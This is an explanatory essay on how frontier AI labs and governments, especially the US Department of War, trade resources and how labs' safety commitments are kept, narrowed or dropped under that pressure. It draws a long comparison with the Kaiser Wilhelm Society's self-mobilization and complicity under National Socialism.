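# How AI labs and states mobilize each other, and what happens to safety commitments

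## Frontier labs, governments and what counts as a safety commitment

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples; xAI, now part of SpaceX, and Meta compete with them. These companies sell to governments, give them access to models for testing, and ask them to impose or relax rules. They have also made many promises about safety, most of which no law required. In 2026, the courts faced the question of whether such promises survive once a lab and a state come to depend on each other.

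Anthropic's terms for national security customers ruled out two uses of its Claude models, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Early in 2026 the US Department of War demanded a term allowing any lawful use, Anthropic refused, and the department excluded Claude from its supply chain as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court opinion that upheld the exclusion. Anthropic had technology the military wanted, and the military had money, prestige and the power to close a market. Such bargains are ordinary, but outsiders know the terms of this one because it broke down in public.

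### The parties

The Department of War (the current official name of the Defense Department) buys models and sets the terms of purchase. The government bodies that test models are far smaller. In the United States the main one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

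That British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Ministers set it up without legislation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six arrangements for governing AI, points out that the institute therefore cannot compel a lab to disclose anything, change a model or hold one back.

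Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross a classified threshold of hacking ability. The government then asks the developers of those models to give it access for up to 30 days before releasing them even to selected partners. Participation is voluntary for the labs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the same official write the standard and apply it.

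Some parts of the state have more power over AI labs than others. The department that wanted fewer limits on Claude could use a procurement law against a supplier that refused, while the bodies that examine models for danger mostly depend on the labs' cooperation.

### Five kinds of commitment

A safety commitment is a public or contractual promise by a lab that limits what it will build, release or allow, or that lets outsiders check its work. A statement that a company cares about safety does not qualify, because nobody could show that the company had broken it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) distinguishes setting rules from enforcing them, settling disputes about them and holding violators to account. Labs have set many rules, so it helps to ask who could make a lab keep each kind of commitment.

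Usage limits forbid customers from using a model in certain ways. Anthropic's two prohibitions are the current example. Formally, a usage limit binds the buyer, and the lab can cut off or sue a buyer who ignores it. But nobody outside the contract, including the people the limit protects, can make the lab put the same limit in its next contract.

Safety frameworks are published policies that tie levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. A lab might say, for instance, that it will not release a model that could give real help to someone building a biological weapon unless specified protections are in place. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The lab writes the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, in ways that some observers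 thought weakened it, no outside body could object or impose a penalty, as Rost notes. California has since passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A state authority can enforce these requirements, but the law does not let the state stop a release.

A promise of outside testing commits a lab to letting outsiders examine its models or controls. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump committing each company to work with an "independent external auditor", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'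 safety commitments*. A government or bank that makes an audit a condition of purchase could do better than a regulator without powers, because it can withhold payment if the audit never happens.

Governance promises concern who decides inside the company. They include charters, stated missions, and boards with special duties. Under the same accord, each company is to create a board committee that reviews the reports of its internal and external auditors. The strength of such a promise depends heavily on where the company records it. Directors can dissolve a committee that exists only by their own resolution. If the promise is in the company's legal charter, shareholders or a state attorney general may be able to sue over it.

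Promises to staff cover the freedom to publish, to raise concerns and to disagree without punishment. The accord includes a weak example, the principle that companies should sufficiently empower the personnel who oversee their models. This principle concerns authority within the company and leaves open whether a researcher may take a concern outside it. Employees can sue over a clause in an employment contract, and whistleblower laws sometimes involve a regulator. A dismissed researcher has very little basis for a claim if the company gave only a general assurance that it welcomes dissent.

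Enforcement matters because companies' record on voluntary commitments is patchy. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched documents published by 16 companies up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

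A zero in that exercise means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that they found a breach. Companies also have more legitimate reasons to say little about security than about any other subject. The scores therefore measure visible compliance, and true compliance may well be higher. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, and with one exception the companies had not promised to publish anything about how they met them, so outsiders often could not tell whether a promise had been kept. The 2026 accord has the same gap so far, since the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, as ABC News reported in November.

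### What can happen to a commitment

Five outcomes cover most of what happens to a promise once somebody leans on it.

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Kept at a cost | The lab honors the promise and loses something it wanted, such as a contract or an early release |
| Narrowed | The lab rewrites the promise so that it covers fewer models, customers or uses |
| Reinterpreted | The wording stays, but the lab or its partner now reads it as permitting more |
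| Dropped | The lab withdraws the promise, or quietly stops acting on it |
| Made binding by someone else | A legislature, court, regulator or contract partner turns the promise into a duty that the lab cannot cancel alone |

The words "at a cost" exclude promises that are easy to keep. If a lab promises not to sell a product nobody has asked for, it will keep its word indefinitely, and an observer will learn nothing from that. Commitments that have never been under pressure are therefore not graded.

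The same commitment can also receive different grades over time. Anthropic narrowed its commitment before the dispute began by loosening its terms for national security customers. In February 2026 it held to the two prohibitions that remained, and it lost the Department of War's business over them. Looking at only one of these periods would make Anthropic seem like either a lab that gives way to a powerful customer or one that stands firm.

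Reinterpretation is the hardest outcome to spot, because there is no new text to compare with the old. Clauses on scope usually leave the most room for it. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which set out the first round of voluntary commitments, limited any commitment that mentioned particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company slightly behind the leader could read that as exempting nearly everything it made. When eight more companies signed two months later, the White House narrowed this loophole by comparing new models with each company's own most advanced model instead. But it kept the word "overall", so a company could still argue that the commitments didn't cover a model that was better at hacking and worse at everything else.

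Labs seldom announce that they are dropping a promise. In mid-2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which it had formed to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and senior safety researchers left. Rost observes that this triggered no accountability mechanism. A commitment that depends on particular people can lapse when they leave, even if no public document changes.

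The companies that signed commitments in 2023 said they intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Three years later, the new accord says only that it "may make sense" to write its steps into law over time, and Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Ball has proposed an option between voluntary promises and mandatory rules. A lab could opt in to oversight by a private body authorized by the government and, in return, gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. It would then have a reason to stay, because leaving would mean losing that protection. Skeptics of voluntary schemes will object that the labs most in need of oversight have the least reason to join, though valuable enough legal protection could change that.

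### When a partnership is the cause

A change to a lab's safety framework doesn't by itself show why the lab made it. If a lab signs a defense contract in March and softens its framework in June, the contract may be the reason. But a rival may also have released a similar model with weaker safeguards in May, the lab may have found that its old threshold measured the wrong thing, or it may have new management. Competition is an especially strong alternative explanation, because a lab that spends more on safety than its rivals bears a cost that they avoid.

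Wang and colleagues found that companies that signed the 2023 commitments earlier tended to score higher, and that the six top scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Early dealings with the White House may have made companies more careful, but it is just as likely that the White House first approached the companies with the most safety work to show. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories disclose what they did in response to each commitment, partly so that outsiders can judge what the companies would have done anyway.

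Four kinds of evidence, of unequal quality, help to tell these explanations apart. Timing is the easiest to get, and it is better for ruling out a partnership as the cause of a change than for showing that it was the cause. A change that came before the negotiations cannot have resulted from them, unless the lab was preparing for them, and a change within days of a government deadline is suspicious.

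Labs explain their revisions in blog posts and interviews, and they prefer explanations that flatter them. When a company credits its new policy to better science, that explanation is worth considering but needs checking. An admission that embarrasses the speaker is stronger evidence of why the policy changed.

Draft contracts, emails and internal memoranda from the time are better evidence than later accounts because they show what people wanted before they knew how things would turn out. Lawsuits make some of these documents public, though judges can interpret the same dispute in opposite ways. In August 2026 a judge in Northern California called the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later two of three appeals judges in Washington held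 that the department had ample support for its security concern, and Anthropic has petitioned against that ruling (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Much of the relevant documentation is also not public. The threshold under Executive Order 14409 is classified, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August.

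Comparisons are probably the most informative evidence and the hardest to arrange. Ideally, one would compare a lab that has a government partnership with a similar lab that doesn't, and see whether both changed their commitments. Few such pairs exist, because the leading American labs all deal with the US government in some form, and even rivals that disagree on most issues signed the September accord. A partial substitute is to compare labs before and after they entered partnerships, since they did so at different dates and on different terms. Another is to compare commitments within a single lab. If it relaxes its rules for military customers but not for others, the change is much better explained by the military customers than by general competition.

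A reasonable standard is to call a partnership the cause of a change when the timing fits and either documents or a comparison supports the claim. Timing and stated reasons alone make the link only plausible.

Historians of science have long studied this problem, often in cases where the archives have since opened. The case they have studied most closely is the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, a German network of elite research institutes, under National Socialism. They found that its scientists frequently offered their work to the state before anyone forced them to. Someone who looks only for government pressure behind a changed safety commitment could miss cases where the AI lab acted first.

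## Self-mobilization in the Kaiser Wilhelm Society

Historians call such unforced offers of expertise to a state self-mobilization. Karl-Heinz Ludwig, a historian of technology, used the idea in a 1974 book on engineers in the Third Reich. Herbert Mehrtens, a historian of mathematics, applied it more broadly to scientists in "Collaborative Relations", a 1992 lecture published in 1994.

*Collaborative relations and irresponsible purity* (Walker, 2024) describes an older view that was more comfortable for scientists. For decades after 1945, most authors held that German science had stayed objective and apolitical while Hitler's regime exploited it. Leaders of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society described themselves in similar terms. Otto Hahn, the chemist who became the first president of its successor, the Max Planck Society, said in 1954 that the institutes had kept their independence only with great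 difficulty. Max Planck, the physicist who led the Kaiser Wilhelm Society from 1930 to 1937, supposedly compared Nazi rule to a thunderstorm, in which a few trees fall and shouting is pointless.

*Eine Erfolgsgeschichte?* ("A Success Story?"), a study of the Society's headquarters by Hachtmann (2004), traces the thunderstorm remark to an interview that one of Planck's colleagues gave in 1985. In the files from before 1945, by contrast, most of the leaders appear to have welcomed the new regime, and they continued to benefit from it until the middle of the war.

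Mehrtens objected to talk of "misuse" because it casts science as an innocent victim. In his account, scientists worked with the regime wherever it needed experts, and advertised their usefulness where it was not obvious. Theoretical physicists, for instance, offered the political leadership nuclear power as a grand new energy technology. The regime also compromised, often relaxing its political demands to get people with the right skills. Mehrtens considered it secondary whether a given scientist acted out of nationalism, anticommunism or ambition.

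Mehrtens had already criticized Ludwig's book in 1980, though he called it the best account of Nazi science policy then available. In Walker's reading, Ludwig still separated a majority of engineers who merely did engineering from a minority of ideologues. Mehrtens' later work drops that distinction. An engineer with no interest in politics can still seek a ministry that wants the work, and Mehrtens called the habit of treating such work as free of politics "irresponsible purity."

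### Telling self-mobilization apart from its neighbors

A state coerces people when it gets its way by threatening those who would otherwise refuse. *Gleichschaltung*, usually translated as "coordination", was the Nazi regime's program of forcing institutions to conform politically. Friedrich Glum, who ran the Society's headquarters until 1937, described his own strategy as "self-coordination", meaning that the Society would make certain changes itself to avoid pressure from the regime. The Society acted more willingly than if it had simply obeyed, but it was still responding to the regime's demands.

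Experts can put their work at a government's disposal without ideological conversion, which is a change in what they believe. Co-optation occurs when critics or reformers inside an institution end up serving the aims they meant to restrain. The term fits the Society's leaders poorly, since most of them favored rearmament from the beginning.

Historians have not turned self-mobilization into a checklist, but their evidence suggests a test with four parts:

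1. The offer comes before the demand. Letters or minutes have to show experts proposing the work before an official requires it.
2. The experts adapt their aims. They take up new problems, or drop old ones, to suit the state. Selling the state something they would have made anyway is ordinary trade.
3. They expect a return, such as money, staff, status or freedom to work.
4. They could have refused at a cost that people in their position could bear.

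An early offer to help a government is weak evidence of enthusiasm unless the person making it could safely have refused. People who fear a government often guess what it wants and volunteer it, and their surviving letters look much like those of enthusiasts.

The same test, whether the offer came before any demand, applies to a company. An AI lab meets it if it drafts looser limits on military use and takes them to a defense ministry unprompted, but not if it loosens the same limits after an ultimatum. The test doesn't settle whether the lab's decision was right.

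### Foundation and secret army work

The German state, private industry and scientists set up the Society in 1911 for research outside the universities. According to Heim, Sachse and Walker's *The Kaiser Wilhelm Society under National Socialism*, private donors paid for most of the first institutes, which studied subjects of interest to German industry and did not require their researchers to teach. Military strength was part of the case for founding the Society. In a 1909 memorandum to the Kaiser, the theologian Adolf von Harnack, who became its first president, called armed power and science the two pillars of Germany's greatness.

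The Max Planck Society's *History of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society* records that the Society kept the emperor's name after Germany became a republic in 1918, although left-wing members of parliament repeatedly tried to have it changed. The Society also continued its military work, which it had to hide from the Allies and from critics at home because the Treaty of Versailles restricted German armaments. From 1926, six institutes, including those for metals and iron research, carried out projects for the army with Harnack's explicit approval, and two more joined in 1929.

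An officer in civilian clothes delivered the army's payments to the Society's headquarters by hand. The payments were small, and at the end of 1929 the army's ordnance office noted with approval that the institutes were doing the work largely without pay. The work was so secret that in December 1933 the director of the iron institute refused to tell headquarters what he was doing for the military.

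Nobody was threatening the institutes in the 1920s, so they could have refused. The poor pay suggests that patriotism and the hope of later favors mattered more than immediate income. Harnack wrote to the ordnance office in July 1926 to approve the cooperation, but Hachtmann does not show whether the army or the institutes first proposed it.

Headquarters' initiative is easier to see in the small foreign policy it also ran. In October 1932, before Hitler became chancellor, it took over an observatory in Danzig, a largely German city that the Versailles settlement had separated from Germany. Planck later explained that the reasons were more cultural than scientific, since the Society wanted to strengthen the German presence there. In July 1934 Glum's deputy, Max Lucas von Cranach, toured Latvia and Estonia to build ties with German cultural institutions. He reported to the Foreign Office that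 the Society, as a private body, was especially well suited to such delicate relations. The Society was offering to help the government where official diplomacy had run into difficulty.

### The dismissals of 1933

In April 1933 the new regime passed a law to remove people of Jewish descent from public service. According to MacTutor's *The Kaiser Wilhelm Society*, one Jewish grandparent was enough. Planck went to see Hitler but achieved nothing. The Society then dismissed 126 employees, 104 of them scientists, according to the Max Planck Society's *Jewish scientists are dismissed from the Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes*. Some rebuilt their careers abroad, while others never re-established themselves. Four of the expelled scientists were murdered in concentration camps.

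The losses were uneven across institutes. Fritz Haber's institute for physical chemistry had many researchers whom the law classed as "non-Aryan", while the institute for breeding research had never hired a Jewish scientist. Colleagues' reactions ranged from passive acceptance to active encouragement, according to *How research and funding were “Aryanised”*, an account by the DFG, Germany's main research funding body. Many junior researchers saw openings for themselves, and many scientists shared the racism behind the law. Hahn proposed a protest to Planck, but protests remained isolated.

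When the Society's leaders did object, they objected to particular cases and did not challenge antisemitism as a principle. Hachtmann finds that Planck and others were indignant about the shabby treatment of a man like Haber, who had served his country in the First World War.

Mehrtens called the scientists' largely silent acceptance of the dismissals the "fundamental compromise". The dismissals do not count as self-mobilization, because a law demanded them. But the Society had some discretion and used it inconsistently. The historians Helmuth Albrecht and Armin Hermann found in 1990 that its leaders went to considerable expense to get around the rules in some cases and applied them with great precision in others. The compromise preserved the institutes, which now had posts to fill, and showed the regime how much the remaining scientists would accept.

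### Planck's tree in the wind

Planck said of headquarters' tactics that one had to behave "like a tree in the wind". The Society would give way where it had no alternative and reassert its independence once the pressure fell. If this was the strategy, we would expect the Society to have moved away from the regime when the regime stopped threatening it.

The threats were real at first, with talk of dissolving the Society in 1933 and 1934. In December 1933 Planck wrote to the war minister that the Society wished to expand and intensify its work with the army and navy. He was defending it to other ministers against a charge of pacifism that same week, so the letter looks much like volunteering out of fear. But Planck could truthfully point to years of secret cooperation, which nobody had used threats to obtain.

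The danger to the Society had passed by about 1935. Once the regime had committed to rapid rearmament, it treated the Society carefully, like a raw egg in Hachtmann's phrase. The Society used these safer years to move closer to the regime, which is the best evidence against the tree metaphor.

Ernst Telschow was the main organizer of this change. He was a chemist who had taken his doctorate under Hahn and then run his father's bakery business. He joined the Society's headquarters in 1931 and the Nazi party on May 1, 1933. In the spring of 1936, the chemical company IG Farben was looking for someone to coordinate research within the government staff that managed Germany's raw materials. Richard Kuhn, one of the Society's leading chemists, proposed Telschow. Planck had no objection, as long as Telschow's work at headquarters did not suffer.

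Telschow started in July 1936, about three months before the regime adopted the Four Year Plan, its program for preparing the economy for war. A post was already open, so the Society's offer was not wholly unprompted, but nobody ordered the Society to fill it. The new staff became a major source of research contracts and funds for the Society.

A year later Telschow replaced Glum. Glum was a conservative who admired Mussolini, but in 1930 he had written against single-party rule, and his contacts among the old elite were losing their value. In April 1936 Telschow joined the Aero-Club, where the new elite met. The club was under Hermann Göring's patronage, and its members included government ministers, senior officers and industrialists. Planck and Glum had also received invitations but did not join. Telschow later sent leather-bound copies of the Society's yearbook to Hitler, Göring and Himmler,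 and linen-bound copies to less important figures. He advised institute directors to cultivate local party officials, and the advice eventually became a strict instruction.

The Society was also prepared to take up a new field of research to gain a patron. In the early 1940s its headquarters developed serious plans for an institute of film research, with the explicit aim of getting closer to Joseph Goebbels' propaganda ministry, where the Society had few contacts. The course of the war ended the plans. The episode comes close to a pure case of self-mobilization because, as far as Hachtmann's evidence goes, no ministry had demanded the institute and the Society would have risked little by not pursuing it.

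Telschow's opinions changed along with his contacts. In August 1933 he noted that Herbert Backe, a senior agriculture official, belonged to the extreme wing of the party. By mid-1944 Backe was a government minister and Telschow was inviting him home for supper. Hachtmann sees this as part of a wider pattern in which people first adjusted for practical reasons and gradually came to believe in what they were doing. An institution can therefore begin to mobilize itself with very few true believers on its staff.

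Hachtmann calls the result a "golden chain". The Society tied itself to the regime voluntarily and profited from it, but by 1936 at the latest it could no longer have turned back, even if its leaders had wanted to. Whether the Society could have refused therefore depends on the date, because each bargain made the next refusal harder.

### The war and the institutes' crimes

The Society grew from 34 institutes to 43 during the war. Albert Vögler, a steel industrialist who became president in July 1941, told the institutes that they had to be obsessed with the belief that their results would help to secure victory. In November 1944, with defeat months away, he urged the directors to act against defeatism and, in extreme cases, to report people to the authorities, and no director contradicted him.

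The Society also lent its name to the military. The army's ordnance office wanted a microbiological research station on the Aegean island of Thassos, which Bulgaria then controlled, but did not want to appear in the contract, so the Society took its place. The Bulgarian partners did not know the station's real purpose. The historian Susanne Heim suspects that the Germans tested biological weapons there. Telschow remarked in 1943 that the Society wanted to help the ordnance office because the office occasionally helped the Society too. His remark fits the historian Mitchell Ash's description of science and politics as resources for each other.

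The Society's institutes for anthropology and brain research and its German Research Institute for Psychiatry took a direct part in crimes against patients and prisoners. Heim and colleagues list forced sterilization, the "euthanasia" campaigns to murder children and adults whom the regime considered unworthy of life, and experiments on people inside and outside concentration camps. The anthropology institute trained SS doctors and judges for the sterilization courts. Brain researchers acquired the brains of murdered children.

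Otmar von Verschuer, who directed the anthropology institute from 1942, regarded his former student Josef Mengele as a collaborator while Mengele worked at Auschwitz. The Berlin institute helped plan Mengele's research on twins and examined organs from prisoners whom the SS had selected and murdered. About 200 blood samples from Auschwitz were used in an attempt to develop a scientific test for race.

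Nobody forced the scientists to do this work. Heim and colleagues conclude that the regime differed from democratic states mainly in what it allowed researchers to do. It lifted restrictions on experimenting on certain groups of people, and some scientists took advantage of that. In return, they got access to people who could not refuse. By a narrow definition, these researchers had more scientific freedom than their colleagues abroad, which is a reason to be careful with the word "autonomy" when it refers only to the researchers.

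Reinhard Rürup, one of the historians who led the Max Planck Society's inquiry into this past, argued that, contrary to the postwar story, quite a few researchers had tried to make the political system serve their own goals. Heim and colleagues go further, arguing that Germany could fight for six years only because its leading scientists were mobilized or mobilized themselves. That is plausible for weapons and materials research but hard to test, since nobody can say how long the war would have lasted without these scientists.

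### What the budgets show

Money is the easiest benefit of self-mobilization to measure. Hachtmann compares the Society's official income with that of the Prussian Academy of Sciences, an older body that had more humanities scholars and much less to offer the military.

| Year | Kaiser Wilhelm Society (thousand Reichsmarks) | Prussian Academy (thousand Reichsmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 7,978 | 596 |
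| 1933 | 5,310 | 445 |
| 1936 | 5,727 | 544 |
| 1938 | 9,649 | 546 |
| 1941 | 10,394 | 680 |
| 1942 | 14,300 | 563 |

Hachtmann writes that the Society's budget nearly doubled from 1936 to 1938 and tripled between 1933 and 1942–44, while the Academy's rose by about a quarter. The yearly figures show slightly smaller increases for the Society, 68% over the two years and a factor of about 2.7 over the longer period. They are consistent with the increase Hachtmann gives for the Academy.

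Starting in 1933 also makes the growth look larger, because the Depression had cut the Society's income by a third since 1930. In 1927 the Society had taken in almost 10 million Reichsmarks, slightly more than in 1938, although the figures up to 1933 are partly estimated. But even measured from 1930, the Society's income had grown by 79% by 1942, while the Academy's had fallen by about 6%. The gap widened most between 1941 and 1942, as Germany's hopes of a quick victory failed. The Society's income rose by 38% in that year and the Academy's fell by 17%, so a general rise in spending on scholarship cannot explain the Society's gain.

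There were similar differences within the Society. The official budget of the metals institute, whose research rearmament needed most urgently, rose from 84,000 Reichsmarks in 1936 to 418,400 in 1938. Over the same two years, the budget of the leather institute, which worked on substitute materials, grew by about half, and that of the institute for work physiology grew by less than 6%.

Actual income was higher than the published figures because many institutes had special budgets and secret funds outside the official accounts. Hachtmann estimates that the difference was at least a third of the published figures from 1936 or 1939. In one department of the brain research institute, the gap was 46% in 1941.

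According to the minutes of a November 1938 meeting at the metals institute, an SS officer on its board controlled fines that metal companies had paid, and said he would rather give them to the institute than to the treasury. The board welcomed the offer, on condition that the institute handle the money discreetly and keep it out of the regular budget. In other cases, headquarters and the directors concealed income even from the boards. From 1942 at the latest, money was a poor measure of an institute's support, because institutes also needed high priority ratings for their projects and exemptions from military service for their staff, which do not appear in budgets.

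Budgets cannot show whether an institute or the regime acted first. A fivefold increase could mean that the institute courted the regime, or that the regime singled it out and pressed it into service. Only the letters and minutes can show which happened. Similarly, the size of an AI lab's defense contracts indicates how much a government wants the lab's products, but not whether the lab changed its aims to win the business.

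### Survival or partnership

Kristie Macrakis reached a milder verdict in *Surviving the Swastika* (1993), her history of the Society. She concluded that it had responded to the regime with accommodation and "passive opposition". Basic biological research survived in its institutes, some scientists shut out of the universities found a niche there, and the Society came through the regime's attempts to nazify it more intact than the universities did. Macrakis acknowledged some complicity during the war.

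Heim and colleagues, who took part in the Max Planck Society's own later research program, summarize its very different conclusions. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society defended its power to run its own affairs, but almost any institution would have done so, and this was not opposition. It pursued its own agenda and prospered, and it was an integral part of a system of domination that ended in war and genocide.

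Much of Macrakis' evidence is compatible with these findings. An organization can shelter a few outcasts and protect some basic research while its metals institute helps arm the state. Macrakis compared the Society with the universities and asked how much of it the regime had taken over. The research program asked what the Society had done for the regime, and on that question its case is much stronger. Hachtmann searched extensively through the headquarters records, where passive opposition ought to have left some trace, and found no wish to change course before 1943 or 1944.

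This evidence is mainly about administrators, and individual scientists were harder to classify. Ludwig Prandtl, the head of the institute for fluid dynamics, appealed to senior officials on behalf of people in political trouble, but in 1938 he also wrote admiringly of Hitler to a colleague in England.

The leaders' freedom to refuse also counts against the explanation that they cooperated to survive. Planck turned down invitations from Göring and Goebbels in 1936 and remained in office. Carl Bosch, his successor as president, attacked the regime fairly openly in a speech in May 1939. Bosch immediately lost his political contacts but stayed president until his death the following year. Less famous people had less protection, but the Society's leaders were more likely to lose influence than liberty if they refused, and few were willing to give up even their influence.

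Readers have reason to be suspicious when an institution pays for an inquiry into its own past. These historians' conclusions are easier to trust because they embarrassed their sponsor.

The program's historians also disagreed with Mehrtens' term "collaboration". Heim and colleagues prefer "cooperation", because they think "collaboration" might suggest that science and politics stand on opposite sides and that a scientist who worked with the regime was a traitor to science. Walker, one of the three, has since praised Mehrtens' term for capturing the essence of the relationship, so the disagreement is not deep. "Cooperation" describes more accurately how the two sides dealt with each other, but it sounds harmless.

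The Max Planck Society was slow to accept any of this. Telschow helped run its administration until 1960, and Verschuer held a university chair until 1965. In 1986 the Free University of Berlin decided to put up a plaque at the former anthropology institute describing the institute's contribution to selection and murder, but the Max Planck Society refused to share responsibility for the text. In the same decade the biochemist Benno Müller-Hill published evidence linking two of the institutes to Mengele's experiments, and historians followed.

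Hubert Markl, a biologist and president of the Max Planck Society, set up a historical commission in 1997. Most of the scientists concerned were dead by then, but some members of the society still accused the commission of disparaging its own institution. In the summer of 2001, Markl spoke at a conference that survivors of the twin experiments attended. He said that the Max Planck Society, as the heir of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, had to accept responsibility for its guilt. He apologized to the victims, living and dead, and expressed "the deepest regret, compassion, and shame" that scientists had committed and supported such crimes and had failed to prevent them.

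## What labs and governments give each other

Telschow remarked that the Society helped the army's ordnance office because the office sometimes helped the Society. Mitchell Ash, a historian of science at the University of Vienna, gave a general account of such exchanges of favors in a 2002 essay whose German title translates as "Science and Politics as Resources for One Another". He treats scientists as a self-confident elite who seek arrangements with politicians to get support for their work. In his account, politicians agree because the scientists are useful to them. He expects such alliances in democracies as well as dictatorships.

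Ash built on Mehrtens's summary of the exchange, in which a scientific discipline supplies knowledge and political loyalty and receives material resources and legitimacy in return. Some of the people involved also saw it as a trade. According to the historian Jonathan Harwood, when German radio called for "science in the service of the war" in 1939, scientists privately turned the slogan into "war in the service of science".

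Ash (2015), in *Ressourcenaustausche* ("Exchanges of Resources"), sorts resources into people, institutional means and ideological meanings. Institutional means include money, rooms, equipment and research methods. Ideological meanings are claims about what research stands for, such as the greatness of the nation. Ash counts the emperor's name, which the Kaiser Wilhelm Society kept after 1918, as a symbolic resource, though it provided no money. In 1922 the Society's headquarters also moved into his former palace in Berlin.

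A fourth kind is reflecting on one's own conduct, or avoiding such reflection. When the institutes' directors tried to regain their influence in the early 1920s, they cited their war work as a point in their favor and did not examine its morality.

The historian Arne Schirrmacher asked what would not count as a resource on this account. Ash replied that the answer depends on the particular situation. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. A workable restriction is to count something as a resource only if one side asked for it, gave something up for it or feared losing it.

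### What governments offer

The table sorts the main exchanges between the US government and the frontier labs by Ash's first three kinds.

| Kind of resource | From government to labs | From labs to government |
|---|---|---|
| People | Army reserve commissions for technology executives (2025) | Advice on strategy (from 2025), engineers for military commands (2026) |
| Institutional means | Defense contracts (2025), entry to classified networks (2026), help with data centers, export policy | Models, almost free to civilian agencies at first (2025) |
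| Meaning and status | Recognition as vital to national security | Prestige, and arguments about rivalry with China |

Defense contracts are the best-known exchange between labs and governments. On July 14, 2025, the Defense Department's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though the labs could receive much less. OpenAI had won its award a month before the others, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025).

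The awards also conferred status. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) pointed out that xAI received its award shortly after its chatbot Grok had made headlines for promoting Nazi ideology. The department's announcement described frontier AI companies as pioneers in addressing the risks of their technology, which was very good publicity for xAI that month.

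In 2025, the US Army honored four technology executives by commissioning them as reserve officers. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026), they were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir, and Bob McGrew and Kevin Weil, who have both worked at OpenAI. The Army also gained advisers, because their unit, the Executive Innovation Corps, is meant to push new technology into the military.

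Access to classified work is harder to value in dollars. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Under the 2025 contracts, the labs may receive test data for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. A company without such a contract would struggle to learn what the military needs.

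In May 2026 the department signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks, according to DW. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* also lists Oracle. Anthropic was absent because of its dispute over usage limits. In September the department expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's rivals also expanded on unclassified systems at the end of August, when ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

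Civilian agencies made a different bargain, in which they get AI products for almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the federal government, agreed to a price of $1 per agency for a year of ChatGPT. Claude cost the same and Gemini cost 47 cents, according to Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026). In return, the labs get a chance to make their products part of federal employees' daily work, after which they can charge more. GSA says the deals reach about 3.5 million employees.

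Two of the three labs have started charging by use. OpenAI's new deal covers ChatGPT through 2028 (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Agencies get a 50% discount with no minimum order, and OpenAI must give GSA data on agencies' usage and savings, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic agreed to a 40% discount on October 27 (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google extended its deal in November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

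Anthropic's new civilian deal came a month after an appeals court let the Department of War keep excluding Claude. Ash warns against treating "politics" as one actor with one aim, and in this case a lab that had lost favor with the military was still welcome elsewhere in the same government.

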